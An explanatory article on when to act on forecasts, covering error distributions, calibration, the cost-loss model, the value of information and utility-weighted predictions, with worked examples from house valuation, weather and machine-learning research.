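# When to Act on a Forecast: Error Risk, Utility-Weighted Predictions and the Use of Machine Learning in Business Decisions

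## What does a forecast's error have to do with the decision?

A forecast is an estimate of something the forecaster does not yet know, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the price a house will fetch. People mostly want forecasts to help them make decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella or buy the house. Forecasts are rarely exactly right, so anyone who acts on one risks relying on an error. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, addresses how to act under such risks. It now has practical importance for firms that use machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases to predict new ones.

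The decision to act on a forecast should depend not only on the risk of error but also on the consequences of an error and what the decision maker would do otherwise. The meteorologist Allan Murphy wrote, "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value," a line that Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote at the start of *Decisions, decisions…!*, their essay on the value of weather forecasts. In Murphy's view, forecasts acquire value by influencing what people decide. The same applies to their errors, so an error that leaves the best action unchanged does no harm.

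### One number and what lies around it

A point forecast is a single predicted value, with no statement of how far off it may be. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible outcome, so a buyer can read off the chance that a house sells for less than $250,000. An error distribution describes how often, how far and in which direction outcomes differ from the point forecast. People usually compile it from many past cases, once the outcomes are known.

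The American property website Zillow publishes the Zestimate, a machine-learning estimate of a home's market value. In the company's illustration, the point forecast is $260,503, with a range of $226,638 to $307,394 for the eventual sale price. The range is a crude predictive distribution, since Zillow attaches no probability to it, and it extends 18% above the point forecast and 13% below. Zillow also publishes part of the error distribution, based on comparing estimates with sale prices. In its July 2025 figures for homes not on the market, half the estimates came within 7.01% of the sale price and 83.20% came within 20%, so about one in six missed by more than 20%. The figures don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. A buyer would very much want to know this, because a firm that pays the estimated price loses money when the estimate is too high.

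Direction matters because error has two parts, bias and spread. *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists (JWGFVR), defines bias roughly as the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome. Spread is how widely the outcomes scatter around the forecasts once the bias is removed. A valuer who is 5% too high on every house has bias but no spread, and a client who knows this can correct every valuation perfectly. If a second valuer is 5% too high on half the houses and 5% too low on the rest, the error is all spread, and no fixed correction helps. Both valuers have a median error of 5%, so they would look identical in a table like Zillow's.

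The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. *Metrics Matter* (Gordon, 2005), written for mortgage lenders on behalf of the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, explains that if a valuation model's forecast standard deviation is 10%, about 68% of sale prices should fall within 10% of the estimate and about 95% within 20%. Those percentages assume that errors follow a bell curve, which real errors may not. If Zillow's errors followed a bell curve with their reported median of 7.01%, about 95% of homes would sell within 20% of the estimate, but Zillow reports 83%. Errors above 20% are therefore about three times as common as they would be under a bell curve. This must be partly because the national figure combines places where prices are easy to estimate with places where they are hard to estimate; the median error is 4.27% in Las Vegas and 12.03% in Vermont.

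A point forecast also doesn't show whether it is the mean, the median or some other feature of the predictive distribution. The best forecast is the mean if forecasters are scored on squared error, and the median if they are scored on absolute error. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset whose price distribution has a long upper tail. The median was 0.455 times the mean, while the best forecast under a third common measure (error relative to the forecast) was 2.366 times the mean. Three forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore honestly publish numbers that differ by a factor of five. Over 100,000 simulated days, a "pessimist" who predicted 0.05 every day had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96) than a statistician who knew the process and predicted its mean (0.97). A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a forecast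 suits a given decision.

Spread can come from randomness in the world or from information the model lacks. Two identical houses may sell for different prices because different bidders turned up, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. A model may also misjudge a house because it has no data on the state of the kitchen. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a visit would reduce it. Zillow's median error falls from 7.01% to 1.83% once a home is on the market, and the company credits the listing data. Much of the error on unlisted homes therefore seems to come from missing information, though the comparison is imperfect because an asking price can also influence the sale price it helps to predict.

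The boundary between aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until someone measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it lands. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and argues that researchers use the two terms for more distinct quantities than two terms can cover. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a growing number of challenges to the split. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from the decision instead, and to measure uncertainty by the loss a decision maker expects from the best action open to her. If her loss is the square of her error, this measure is the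 variance of her predictive distribution (the standard deviation squared). Someone with a different loss gets a different measure from the same beliefs. In practice, the old distinction is still useful for deciding whether more information would shrink the spread and improve the decision enough to justify its price.

### From probabilities to an action

Decision theorists describe a choice by its acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the things the decision maker can do, states are the facts outside her control, and an act together with a state produces an outcome. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the decision maker, given the action taken. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

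EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(s, a)

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, u(s, a) is the utility of act a in state s, and the sum runs over all states. Under expected utility theory, the best act is the one with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Suppose being dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The forecast and the walker's ranking of the outcomes are the same in both cases, and the decision changes only because of how much better one outcome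 is than another.

Utility need not rise in proportion to money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, so a risk-neutral buyer, who cares only about the average payoff, would expect to gain 1,000. A risk-averse buyer accepts a lower average in return for less chance of a bad outcome, and the pauper has good reason to be risk-averse because the loss would ruin him. Philosophers disagree over whether the shrinking value of extra money explains all reasonable caution. The encyclopedia's companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), describes expected utility as the prevailing theory but lists risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it.

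The natural benchmark for an act's expected utility to beat is that of the fallback action, which is what the decision maker would do without the forecast. For a firm offered a house, the fallback is usually to decline, at a profit of zero. For the walker, it is whichever act is best given the base rate, which is how often it rains in general. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, includes options of this kind among the acts to be compared. A "safe" act with a guaranteed payoff has a utility, and so does abstention, where the system passes the case to a person.

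Palmer and Richardson score weather forecasts on a scale where acting on the base rate scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1. They tested forecasts of days with more than 5 mm of rain in Europe in the summer of 2014. Users whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss at stake would have done better to follow the base rate than the European weather centre's single high-resolution forecast. The centre also makes an ensemble forecast by running the model many times and taking the share of runs with more than 5 mm of rain as the probability of that much rain. This forecast helped a much wider range of users.

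### Calibration is not accuracy

Multiplying probabilities by utilities is only useful if the probabilities match what happens. The standard test is calibration, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the cases given a 70% probability should happen. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves that if a decision maker's forecasts are calibrated within each group of cases that have the same stakes, then a policy's total expected utility over all the cases equals the total utility it actually produces. The policy with the higher expected utility therefore turns out better overall, though not in every case.

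However, it is easy to make a calibrated forecast that is useless. In Höltgen's version of the umbrella problem, carrying an umbrella brings a loss of 1 on a dry day and none on a wet day, while going without one brings a loss of 3 on a wet day. Carrying the umbrella is therefore better whenever the probability of rain exceeds 0.25. As an invented example, suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100 and the walker can follow one of three forecasters.

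| Forecaster | Forecasts over 100 days | What the walker does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% every day | Carries the umbrella every day | 70 |
| Informed | 10% on 60 days, 60% on 40 days | Carries it on 40 days | 34 |
| Perfect | 0% on 70 days, 100% on 30 days | Carries it on 30 days | 0 |

All three forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Of the informed forecaster's 60 days at 10%, 6 are wet, and of the 40 days at 60%, 24 are wet. Yet the base-rate forecaster gives the walker the same result as the fallback, while the informed one halves the loss. Simeone makes the same point more generally. Acting on a calibrated forecast as if it were the truth is the best policy among those that use only the forecast, but the action can't vary if the forecast never does. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) calls the base-rate forecaster "useless for choosing state-contingent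 actions", meaning actions that fit the circumstances.

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens, and a forecaster can be quite accurate without being calibrated. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains half the time. The first always gives a 50% chance of rain. The second is certain and correct on 99% of days and slightly off on the rest, giving 49% when the true frequency is 51% and 51% when it is 49%. Only the first is calibrated, but the second is at least as useful in every decision problem, and often more useful.

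Other calibration errors do harm users. Suppose an overconfident forecaster in the same climate gives 0% on half the days and 100% on the other half, when the true frequencies are 10% and 90%. A user pays 1 for protection and loses 20 if it rains when she is unprotected. If she trusts the forecasts, she loses an average of 2 on the days she goes unprotected and pays 1 on the others, for an average of 1.5 a day. Although the forecaster is right nine times in ten, she would do better to ignore the forecasts and buy protection every day, at a cost of 1. A forecast can also be accurate and calibrated but useless, and JWGFVR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

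### When the spread makes no difference

Suppose a firm can buy an asset at 100, and its true expected resale value, given all the evidence, is 106. Profit is the resale price minus 100. The payoff is therefore linear in the price: each unit the price gains or loses moves profit by exactly one unit. It follows that

expected profit = E[resale price − 100] = E[resale price] − 100 = 6

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. The spread does not appear anywhere in the calculation. If resale prices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the firm loses money on about 12% of such purchases. With a standard deviation of 25 it loses money on about 40% of them. A risk-neutral firm should buy in both cases, because the fallback earns 0 and the purchase earns 6 on average, the high prices making up for the low ones.

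A firm that acted only when the risk of error was low would refuse the asset with the wide spread and give up 6 each time. Over 100 such purchases it would give up an expected 600. If the errors were independent of one another, the chance of an overall loss on those 100 purchases would be under 1%. (Houses in one falling market would not be independent, which makes the total riskier but leaves the expected 600 as it was.)

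The example assumes that 106 really is the expected value, that payoffs are linear and that the firm does not mind risk. Error changes the right action in these circumstances:

- The firm has a raw forecast, which is not yet an expected value: it may be a median, or a noisy number that the firm should first pull back toward the average for similar assets.
- Losses are lopsided, so that a miss in one direction costs more than an equal miss in the other.
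- The decision maker is risk-averse and would give up some average profit to avoid the worst outcomes.
- The stated error is wrong, and the gamble is larger than it looks.
- The cases the firm acts on are a biased selection, since it buys where its estimate is high and some estimates are high only by mistake.

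## When is a forecast accurate enough to act on?

A forecast is usually a piece of evidence that a buyer has to combine with what she already knew to get an expected value. The larger the forecast's errors tend to be, the less it should change her mind. Something close to the rule "act only when the risk of error is low" therefore follows from expected value alone, even for a risk-neutral buyer, who can ignore the spread around that value.

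### Shrinking a noisy forecast

Suppose a firm can buy an asset for 100. Before it sees a forecast, it believes that assets of this kind are worth 98 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 and a bell-curve distribution. Its fallback action is therefore to decline. A model then puts the value at 106. If the model's errors also follow a bell curve, average zero and have nothing to do with the asset's true value, the firm's updated expected value is

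updated mean = 98 + w · (106 − 98), with w = 5² / (5² + σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors. The weight w is close to 1 when those errors are small compared with the real differences between assets, and close to 0 when they are large. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls the forecast toward the average.

If σ is 5, the weight is one half and the updated mean is 102, so the firm should buy. If σ is 25, the weight is about 0.04 and the updated mean is 98.3, so it should decline. The break-even σ is about 8.7, which gives a weight of one quarter and an updated mean of 100.

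The firm is risk-neutral in all of these cases. It declines to buy when σ is 25 because a figure of 106 from such a poor model is very weak evidence that the asset is worth more than 98. As before, the chance of a loss doesn't determine the decision. When σ is 5, the firm should buy despite a 29% chance of losing money.

When the error is large, a forecast must be more extreme to justify acting, but it can still be useful. With a σ of 25, the firm should still buy if the model forecasts a value above 150, which would happen for about one asset in fifty. If the forecast is too noisy to change the decision, the firm should use its fallback, which may be to buy. If assets of this kind were worth 103 on average, a forecast of 96 would justify declining when σ is 5 (the updated mean is 99.5) but not when σ is 25 (it is 102.7). The rule should therefore be to depart from the fallback only when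 the forecast is precise enough, given how far it lies from the prior belief, to move the expected value to the other side of the price.

A simple limit on error makes more sense for a firm that doesn't shrink its forecasts and buys whenever the forecast exceeds 100. With a σ of 5, it gains an average of 0.58 per asset offered, not much less than the 0.63 it would gain by shrinking them. With a σ of 25, it loses an average of 0.55. The firm would do better to ignore any model with a σ above about 10.

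### The cost-loss model

Many decisions come down to yes or no, with one uncertain event that matters. Meteorologists have analysed these since the early twentieth century with the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out for users of weather forecasts. A user can pay a cost C to protect herself against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. If the event has probability q, protection costs C for certain, and going without it costs q · L on average. She should protect when q · L is greater than C, which means when

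q > C/L

The ratio C/L is her decision threshold. If protection costs 20 and the loss is 100, she should protect whenever the event is more than 20% likely. At a probability of 25%, the protection she pays for will be unnecessary three times in four. She is right to accept this high risk of error because needless protection wastes 20, while needed protection saves a net 80.

Richardson also gives a threshold for any choice between two actions with two possible outcomes. It is the harm from acting when the event doesn't happen, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from acting when it does. In the example this is 20/(20 + 80), or 20% again. For a firm that gains 10 on a good purchase and loses 30 on a bad one, the threshold is 30/(30 + 10), so the firm should buy only if it is more than 75% sure that the purchase is good. "Low risk of error" therefore means a risk below 25% for this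 firm and below 80% for the user who buys protection.

Some forecasts give only a warning or no warning. Suppose the event happens on 10% of days. Without a forecast, the user with a cost of 20 and a loss of 100 should never protect, at an average expense of 10 a day (always protecting would cost 20). Now she gets a forecast with a hit rate of 80%, meaning that a warning comes before 80% of events, and a false-alarm rate of 10%, meaning that a warning also comes on 10% of the days without an event. Over 100 days there are 8 correct warnings, 9 false alarms and 2 missed events. She pays for protection 17 times and suffers the loss twice, for a total of 540, or 5.4 a day. A perfect forecast would have cost her 2 a day, since she would have protected on 10 days only. Relative economic value expresses the saving as a share of what perfect foresight would save:

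REV = (10 − 5.4) / (10 − 2) = 0.575

This is the scale on which Palmer and Richardson scored rain forecasts for Europe.

More false alarms would erase the saving. At a false-alarm rate of about 36%, there are 32 false alarms in 100 days and the daily expense is back at 10. Only 8 of the 40 warnings are correct, so the chance of the event after a warning is 20%, exactly the user's threshold. At a higher false-alarm rate, a user who heeds every warning does worse than she would with no forecast.

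The same forecast can be valuable to one user and worthless to another. In the table, only the cost of protection varies. The loss is fixed at 100, the hit rate at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 10%.

| Cost of protection | Daily expense without a forecast | Expense if the user heeds every warning | Expense with perfect foresight | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (always protects) | 2.17 | 0.1 | −1.30 |
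| 10 | 10 (either policy) | 3.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 10 (never protects) | 5.4 | 2 | 0.575 |
| 60 | 10 (never protects) | 12.2 | 6 | −0.55 |

The user with very cheap protection should keep it in place every day, because even without a warning the event has a 2.4% chance of happening, which is above her 1% threshold. The user with very expensive protection should never buy it, because even after a warning the chance is only 47%, which is below her 60% threshold. Only users with a C/L between 0.024 and 0.47 have a reason to vary their protection with the forecast. Richardson shows that the relative value of this kind of forecast is highest for the user whose C/L equals the base rate, where it equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (here 0.7).

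He found the same pattern in real forecasts. In the winter of 2001–02, the European weather centre's single forecast of more than 1 mm of rain, made five days ahead, gave users with a C/L of about 0.3 some 40% of the value of perfect foresight. Users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it. Yet all the estimates he lists of real C/L ratios are below 0.2: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users are concerned with events other than 1 mm of rain, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a yes-or-no forecast may be least useful to people whose protection is cheap relative to their losses. A probability forecast suits them better because each user can apply her own threshold.

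Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, point out that relative economic value covers only yes-or-no choices by risk-neutral users. They add that analysts often score a probability forecast as if every user had picked their own best threshold with hindsight, which overstates the forecast's value. Their alternative measure uses expected utility and allows for graded decisions, such as how much water to release from a dam. They tried it on river-flow forecasts in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin, which were typically worth more to risk-averse users. For users whose protection was expensive, treating a graded decision as yes-or-no gave misleading values for forecasts more than a week ahead.

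### What is information worth?

The value of a piece of information is the expected utility of deciding with it minus the expected utility of deciding without it. For a risk-neutral user, this is the most she should pay for it. The user with a cost of 20 should pay up to 4.6 a day for the forecast, and up to 8 for a perfect one. The firm that can buy assets at 100 should pay up to 0.63 per asset for a model with a σ of 5, less than 0.01 for a model with a σ of 25, and 1.15 for knowing each asset's value with certainty.

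None of these values is negative, but two of the relative economic values in the table are, because the table is for users who act on every warning. A user who can ignore the forecast can still do what she would have done without it, so she shouldn't expect to lose by looking at it.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general form of this claim in 1967: if an agent updates her beliefs correctly, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of her decision. He was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. If one probability is correct given a little evidence and another is correct given more, why should anyone prefer to act on the probability that uses more evidence? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, restates Good's proof, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, has a compact version of it. Let e₁, e₂ and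 so on be the possible results of looking. The two options are then worth:

decide now: max over acts a of Σ P(e) · EU(a given e)

look first: Σ P(e) · [max over acts a of EU(a given e)]

Both sums run over the possible results. Someone who decides now must choose one act for all of them, so she gets the maximum of an average. If she looks first, she can choose the best act for each result, which gives her the average of the maxima. The average of the maxima can't be smaller, because she could still choose the same act whatever she saw, and it is larger unless a single act is best after every result.

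The cost-loss example illustrates the proof, with lowest costs in place of highest utilities. Protection always costs 20. Going unprotected costs an average of 47 after a warning, which comes on 17% of days, and 2.4 on other days. The best single policy for all days is never to protect, which costs 10 a day. Protecting only after a warning costs 0.17 × 20 + 0.83 × 2.4, or 5.4 a day.

Frank Ramsey sketched an earlier version of Good's theorem in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published related arguments in 1931. One of Hosiasson's arguments is about actual winnings, not just expected ones. As Torsell reconstructs it, if a bettor's probabilities match how often things happen, she ends up with at least as much over a series of bets when she has more information. Höltgen proves the same link between calibration and results for forecasts. Without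 calibration, Good's theorem concerns only what the agent expects, and any particular piece of evidence may still mislead her.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out what the proof takes for granted:

- The evidence costs nothing, in money or in time.
- Looking doesn't change the facts or the options. Skyrms's example is a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, to make sure that it is, lights it. Schwarz adds the case of a crime novel that is no longer worth reading once someone has looked up the villain.
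- The agent will update by conditionalization, which means that her new probability for each state is her old probability of that state given the evidence, and she knows in advance that she will do so.
- She will then choose the act with the highest expected utility, and knows this too.

The theorem can also fail for agents who follow a non-standard theory of choice. Schwarz thinks Good's conclusion is false as a general claim, partly because of cases in which someone has predicted whether the agent will look at the evidence and set the payoffs accordingly. These cases matter for the foundations of decision theory, but they have little bearing on a firm that reads a house price estimate, since reading the estimate doesn't change the house.

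Users of forecasts are more likely to break the assumption of correct updating. The firm that buys whenever a poor model's figure exceeds 100 loses money by acting on free evidence, and so does the user who heeds every warning from a system with a 50% false-alarm rate. In both cases the loss comes from treating weak evidence as stronger than it is. A firm that knows how large its model's errors are can therefore safely consult even a bad model. If it doesn't know, or if its staff will follow the model's figure regardless, it may be better off without the model.

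### Prediction and judgment

The cost-loss model takes C and L as given, but someone has to work them out. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) builds a model around this task. It defines prediction as finding out which state of the world holds, and judgment as working out the payoff of each action in that state. Its example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank is certain whether the payment is legitimate or fraudulent, the choice is obvious. If it is unsure, it needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying out on a fraud, and a fraud score doesn't contain that information.

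In the model, there are two possible states, and a decision maker chooses between a safe action, which pays S in both, and a risky action, which pays either a high amount R or a low amount r, with S in between. For each state, she initially knows only that the risky action pays R with probability v. Judgment reveals which payoff applies, but it takes time, and delay reduces the value of the payoff. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the safe action is better for someone with neither prediction nor judgment. They also assume that the risky action isn't worth taking if it pays R in only one state and the decision maker can't tell which state she is in.

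As an invented example, suppose R is 100, r is 0, S is 60, v is one half, and the two states are equally likely. Suppose also, for now, that judgment is instant.

| | Without prediction | With perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Without judgment | 60 | 60 |
| With judgment | 70 | 80 |

Perfect prediction by itself does not improve the decision maker's expected payoff. She learns which state she is in but not what the risky action pays there, so its expected payoff is 50 and she stays with the safe action, which pays 60. With judgment but no prediction, she takes the risky action only if it pays 100 in both states, which has a probability of one quarter. With both prediction and judgment, she takes it whenever it pays 100 in the actual state, which has a probability of one half.

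When judgment takes time, a prediction also saves the decision maker from thinking through states that won't occur. Agrawal and colleagues find that better prediction makes quicker judgment more valuable as long as judgment is slow enough that, without a prediction, she would examine at most one state. If judgment is quick enough that she would be willing to examine both states, better prediction makes further gains in speed less valuable, since she now has only one to examine. They assumed in 2018 that only humans could do the judging, but the algebra doesn't depend on this, and the results also hold if a machine works out the payoffs.

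A more accurate model may not improve a firm's decisions until someone has estimated the costs of the different mistakes. Those costs determine how accurate the model needs to be, so a firm can't judge from the model alone whether it is accurate enough.

### How valuable are AI weather forecasts?

Weather forecasting offers some of the best measurements of forecast value because forecasts are frequent and outcomes are public. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) studies Aardvark Weather, an AI model that forecasts directly from raw satellite, ship, balloon and station readings. Aardvark makes a single forecast without estimating its uncertainty. The researchers added random variation inside the model and retrained it briefly to produce an ensemble of 49 forecasts. They compared the relative economic value of the single forecast and the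 ensemble for unusually high and unusually low values of temperature, wind and pressure, each of which occurs about a tenth of the time.

One day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with a C/L between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for those between 0.01 and 0.89. A user with a ratio of 0.03, like the raisin growers, would benefit only from the ensemble. Ten days ahead, the single forecast gave users at most 7% of the value of perfect foresight, and the ensemble gave them at most 32%.

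Part of this gain comes from better accuracy, since the ensemble's average had errors 11% smaller than the single forecast's. But accuracy can't explain all of it, because at about 30 weather stations in the Pacific the ensemble was more valuable to users at every range, even though its average was up to 13% less accurate than the single forecast for temperatures two to four days ahead. The results cover one test year, and the ensemble's probabilities are still considerably worse than those of the European centre's conventional ensemble.

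*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that the AI models it tested had difficulty providing value for rain and wind events when the C/L was below 0.01, and that value fell at longer forecast ranges. Users with ratios this low want to act on very small probabilities, but an ensemble of 49 forecasts can't produce a probability between zero and about 2%.

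Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared an AI ensemble called ArchesWeatherGen with the European centre's conventional ensemble, using forecasts for 2021. They looked for existing formulas for the costs of weather-dependent decisions and found none, possibly because firms keep such figures private. They therefore wrote plausible formulas for protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat and selling wind power in advance. The two systems were about equal on standard accuracy scores for temperature fifteen days ahead. But choosing the AI system cut the simulated costs of frost by up to 15% for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, and raised them by up to 11% for sensitive crops, which even mild cold damages.

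## What does it mean to weight predictions by utility?

"Weighting predictions by utility" has no single standard definition. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and finance all multiply probabilities by some measure of how much the outcomes matter, but they use different measures for different purposes. The result can generally be called a utility-weighted distribution, which is a predictive distribution reweighted by how much each outcome matters to a decision. It guides action and does not represent a belief about what will happen.

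As an invented example, suppose a firm has a 90% chance of losing nothing, a 9% chance of losing 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500. Its expected loss is

0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.9

The 1% outcome accounts for 5 of the 5.9 in expected loss, or 85%. The most likely outcome is no loss, and a forecaster who always predicted it would be right nine times in ten, but that prediction does little to help the firm decide what to do. If each outcome is weighted by its share of the expected loss, the weights are 0%, 15% and 85%.

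These weights show where a forecast error would do the most harm. If the chance of losing 500 is really 2%, the expected loss nearly doubles to 10.9. If the chance of losing 10 is really 18%, the expected loss rises only to 6.8. The firm should therefore spend most of its effort checking the 1% figure.

### Weights need a comparison

The obvious general formula multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, p(y) · u(a, y), and divides by the total so that the weights add up to one. But these weights depend on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius. Adding the same constant to every utility changes the weights without changing which action is best.

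Suppose the firm can buy complete protection for 4. It should, because going without costs 5.9 on average. Now suppose an analyst prefers positive numbers and defines utility as 500 minus the loss. Protection has a utility of 496 and going without has an expected utility of 494.1, so protection is still better by 1.9. But the weights for going without are now 91%, 9% and 0%, so the disaster's weight has fallen from 85% to zero.

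The repair is to weight each outcome by the difference in utility between two actions, a and b:

w(y) = p(y) · |u(a, y) − u(b, y)| / Σ p(y′) · |u(a, y′) − u(b, y′)|

Any constant added to both utilities cancels out. For the choice between buying protection and going without, the weights are:

| Outcome without protection | Probability | Gain from protection | Probability × size of gain | Weight |
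|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0 | 90% | −4 | 3.60 | 39.6% |
| Loss of 10 | 9% | 6 | 0.54 | 5.9% |
| Loss of 500 | 1% | 496 | 4.96 | 54.5% |

An action is better than its alternative exactly when the outcomes in which it does better have more than half of the weight. Protection is wasted 90% of the time, but the outcomes in which it helps have 60.4% of the weight, so the firm should buy it. The threshold in the cost-loss model is the probability at which the weight splits evenly. For the user whose protection costs 20 and whose loss is 100, the threshold is 20%, because the weight is then 0.2 × 80 = 16 for protecting and 0.8 × 20 = 16 against.

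Weighting by differences also removes outcomes that the decision can't affect. Suppose a cheaper form of protection costs 0.5 and prevents the loss of 10 but not the loss of 500. The disaster is then equally bad with or without the protection, apart from the 0.5, and its weight falls to 0.4%. A catastrophe that happens either way is no reason to prefer one action to the other. The drawback is that each set of weights applies to one pair of actions, so a firm with three options has three pairs to compare, each with a different distribution.

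### Simplifying a belief for one decision

Machine-learning researchers started using utility weights because many models are too complicated to use exactly. A Bayesian model combines prior beliefs with data to produce a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world. Researchers often can't compute the posterior, so they replace it with a simpler distribution that resembles it overall and choose the best action under that. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, point out that an approximation can be good overall and still be wrong about the states that determine the decision.

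Their example is the operator of a nuclear power plant who doesn't know the plant's exact temperature. Her posterior has a large hump at safe temperatures and a small one around the temperature at which the plant melts down. She wants to approximate it with a bell curve. A curve fitted to the large hump gives the dangerous temperatures almost no probability. A curve with the same mean and spread as the posterior still understates the chance of overheating, so she wrongly keeps the plant running. Another bell curve fits the posterior less closely but leads her to shut the plant down, which is the decision she would have made using the full posterior.

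To find simplifications of this kind, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues reweight the posterior:

weight(s) ∝ p(s | data) · (M − L(s, a))

Here L(s, a) is the loss from action a in state s, M is a constant larger than any possible loss, and ∝ means "proportional to". The algorithm fits a simple distribution to the reweighted posterior, picks the best action under that distribution, recalculates the weights for that action and repeats until the action stops changing.

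This formula weights by utility rather than by a difference in utility, so the choice of M matters. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues acknowledge that M changes how their algorithm behaves, even though it has no effect on which action is truly best. As M grows, the algorithm turns into an ordinary one that ignores losses. They treat M as a setting to adjust.

They tested the method on 100 small artificial data sets, scoring decisions from 0 (best possible) to 1 (worst). When the loss from a missed case was about five times the loss from a false alarm, weighting by losses improved a standard approximation's score from 0.0099 to 0.0084. When the loss was twenty times as large, the score barely changed, from 0.1891 to 0.1890. A more accurate approximation that ignored the losses scored 0.0011 and 0.0033, respectively. In these tests, making the approximation more accurate improved the score far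 more than adapting a poor one to the decision, and an exact posterior would need no such adaptation.

Later researchers extended the idea, for example to neural networks in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018). *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) applies it to the more accurate approximation that had won the original test. (A related practice is to put the costs of errors into a model's training.)

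### Deciding from a few imagined outcomes

Psychologists use utility weights to explain how people decide when they have time to imagine only a few outcomes. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) develop one such model, utility-weighted sampling, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. They illustrate it with Russian roulette, where a player has a five in six chance of a small thrill, worth 1, and a one in six chance of death, worth minus a billion. If the player imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability, they have to imagine 51 to be 99.99% sure of thinking of death at least once. For a disaster with a one in a million chance, imagining almost 700,000 outcomes would give only an even chance of thinking of it.

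In their model, outcomes come to mind in proportion to probability times the size of the utility at stake:

q(y) ∝ p(y) · |u(a, y) − u(b, y)|

This is the same formula as the repaired weights above. Lieder and colleagues derive it from a statistical method called importance sampling, which draws more examples from the regions that matter most to an average. Under these weights, death is the first outcome that comes to mind more than 99.99% of the time, so a person needs to imagine only one outcome to refuse the game.

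The method then corrects the distortion by weighting each imagined outcome in inverse proportion to how much the sampling exaggerated it. With enough samples, the weighted average is the ordinary expected utility. With few samples, the estimate is biased. In Russian roulette, a single sample makes the game look about six times as bad as it is, but the player still makes the right choice, and does so much sooner.

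With the correction, a person can choose between two actions by a simple rule, which is to imagine a few outcomes, count how often each action does better, and take the one that does better more often. In one of their examples, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. The gamble pays $9 on average, so a risk-neutral person should take it. Winning beats the sure dollar by $98 and losing falls short of it by $2, so the weights are 0.1 × 98 = 9.8 for winning and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for losing, which makes winning 84% of the total. Someone who imagines two outcomes with these weights, and tosses a coin if they favor different actions, takes the gamble 84% of the time. If outcomes came to mind at their natural frequency, at least one of the two would be a win only 19% of the time.

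### Prices and worst cases

Financial economists multiply probabilities by marginal utility, which is the value of one more dollar in a given state of the world. The weights are

π*(s) = p(s) · m(s) / Σ p(s′) · m(s′)

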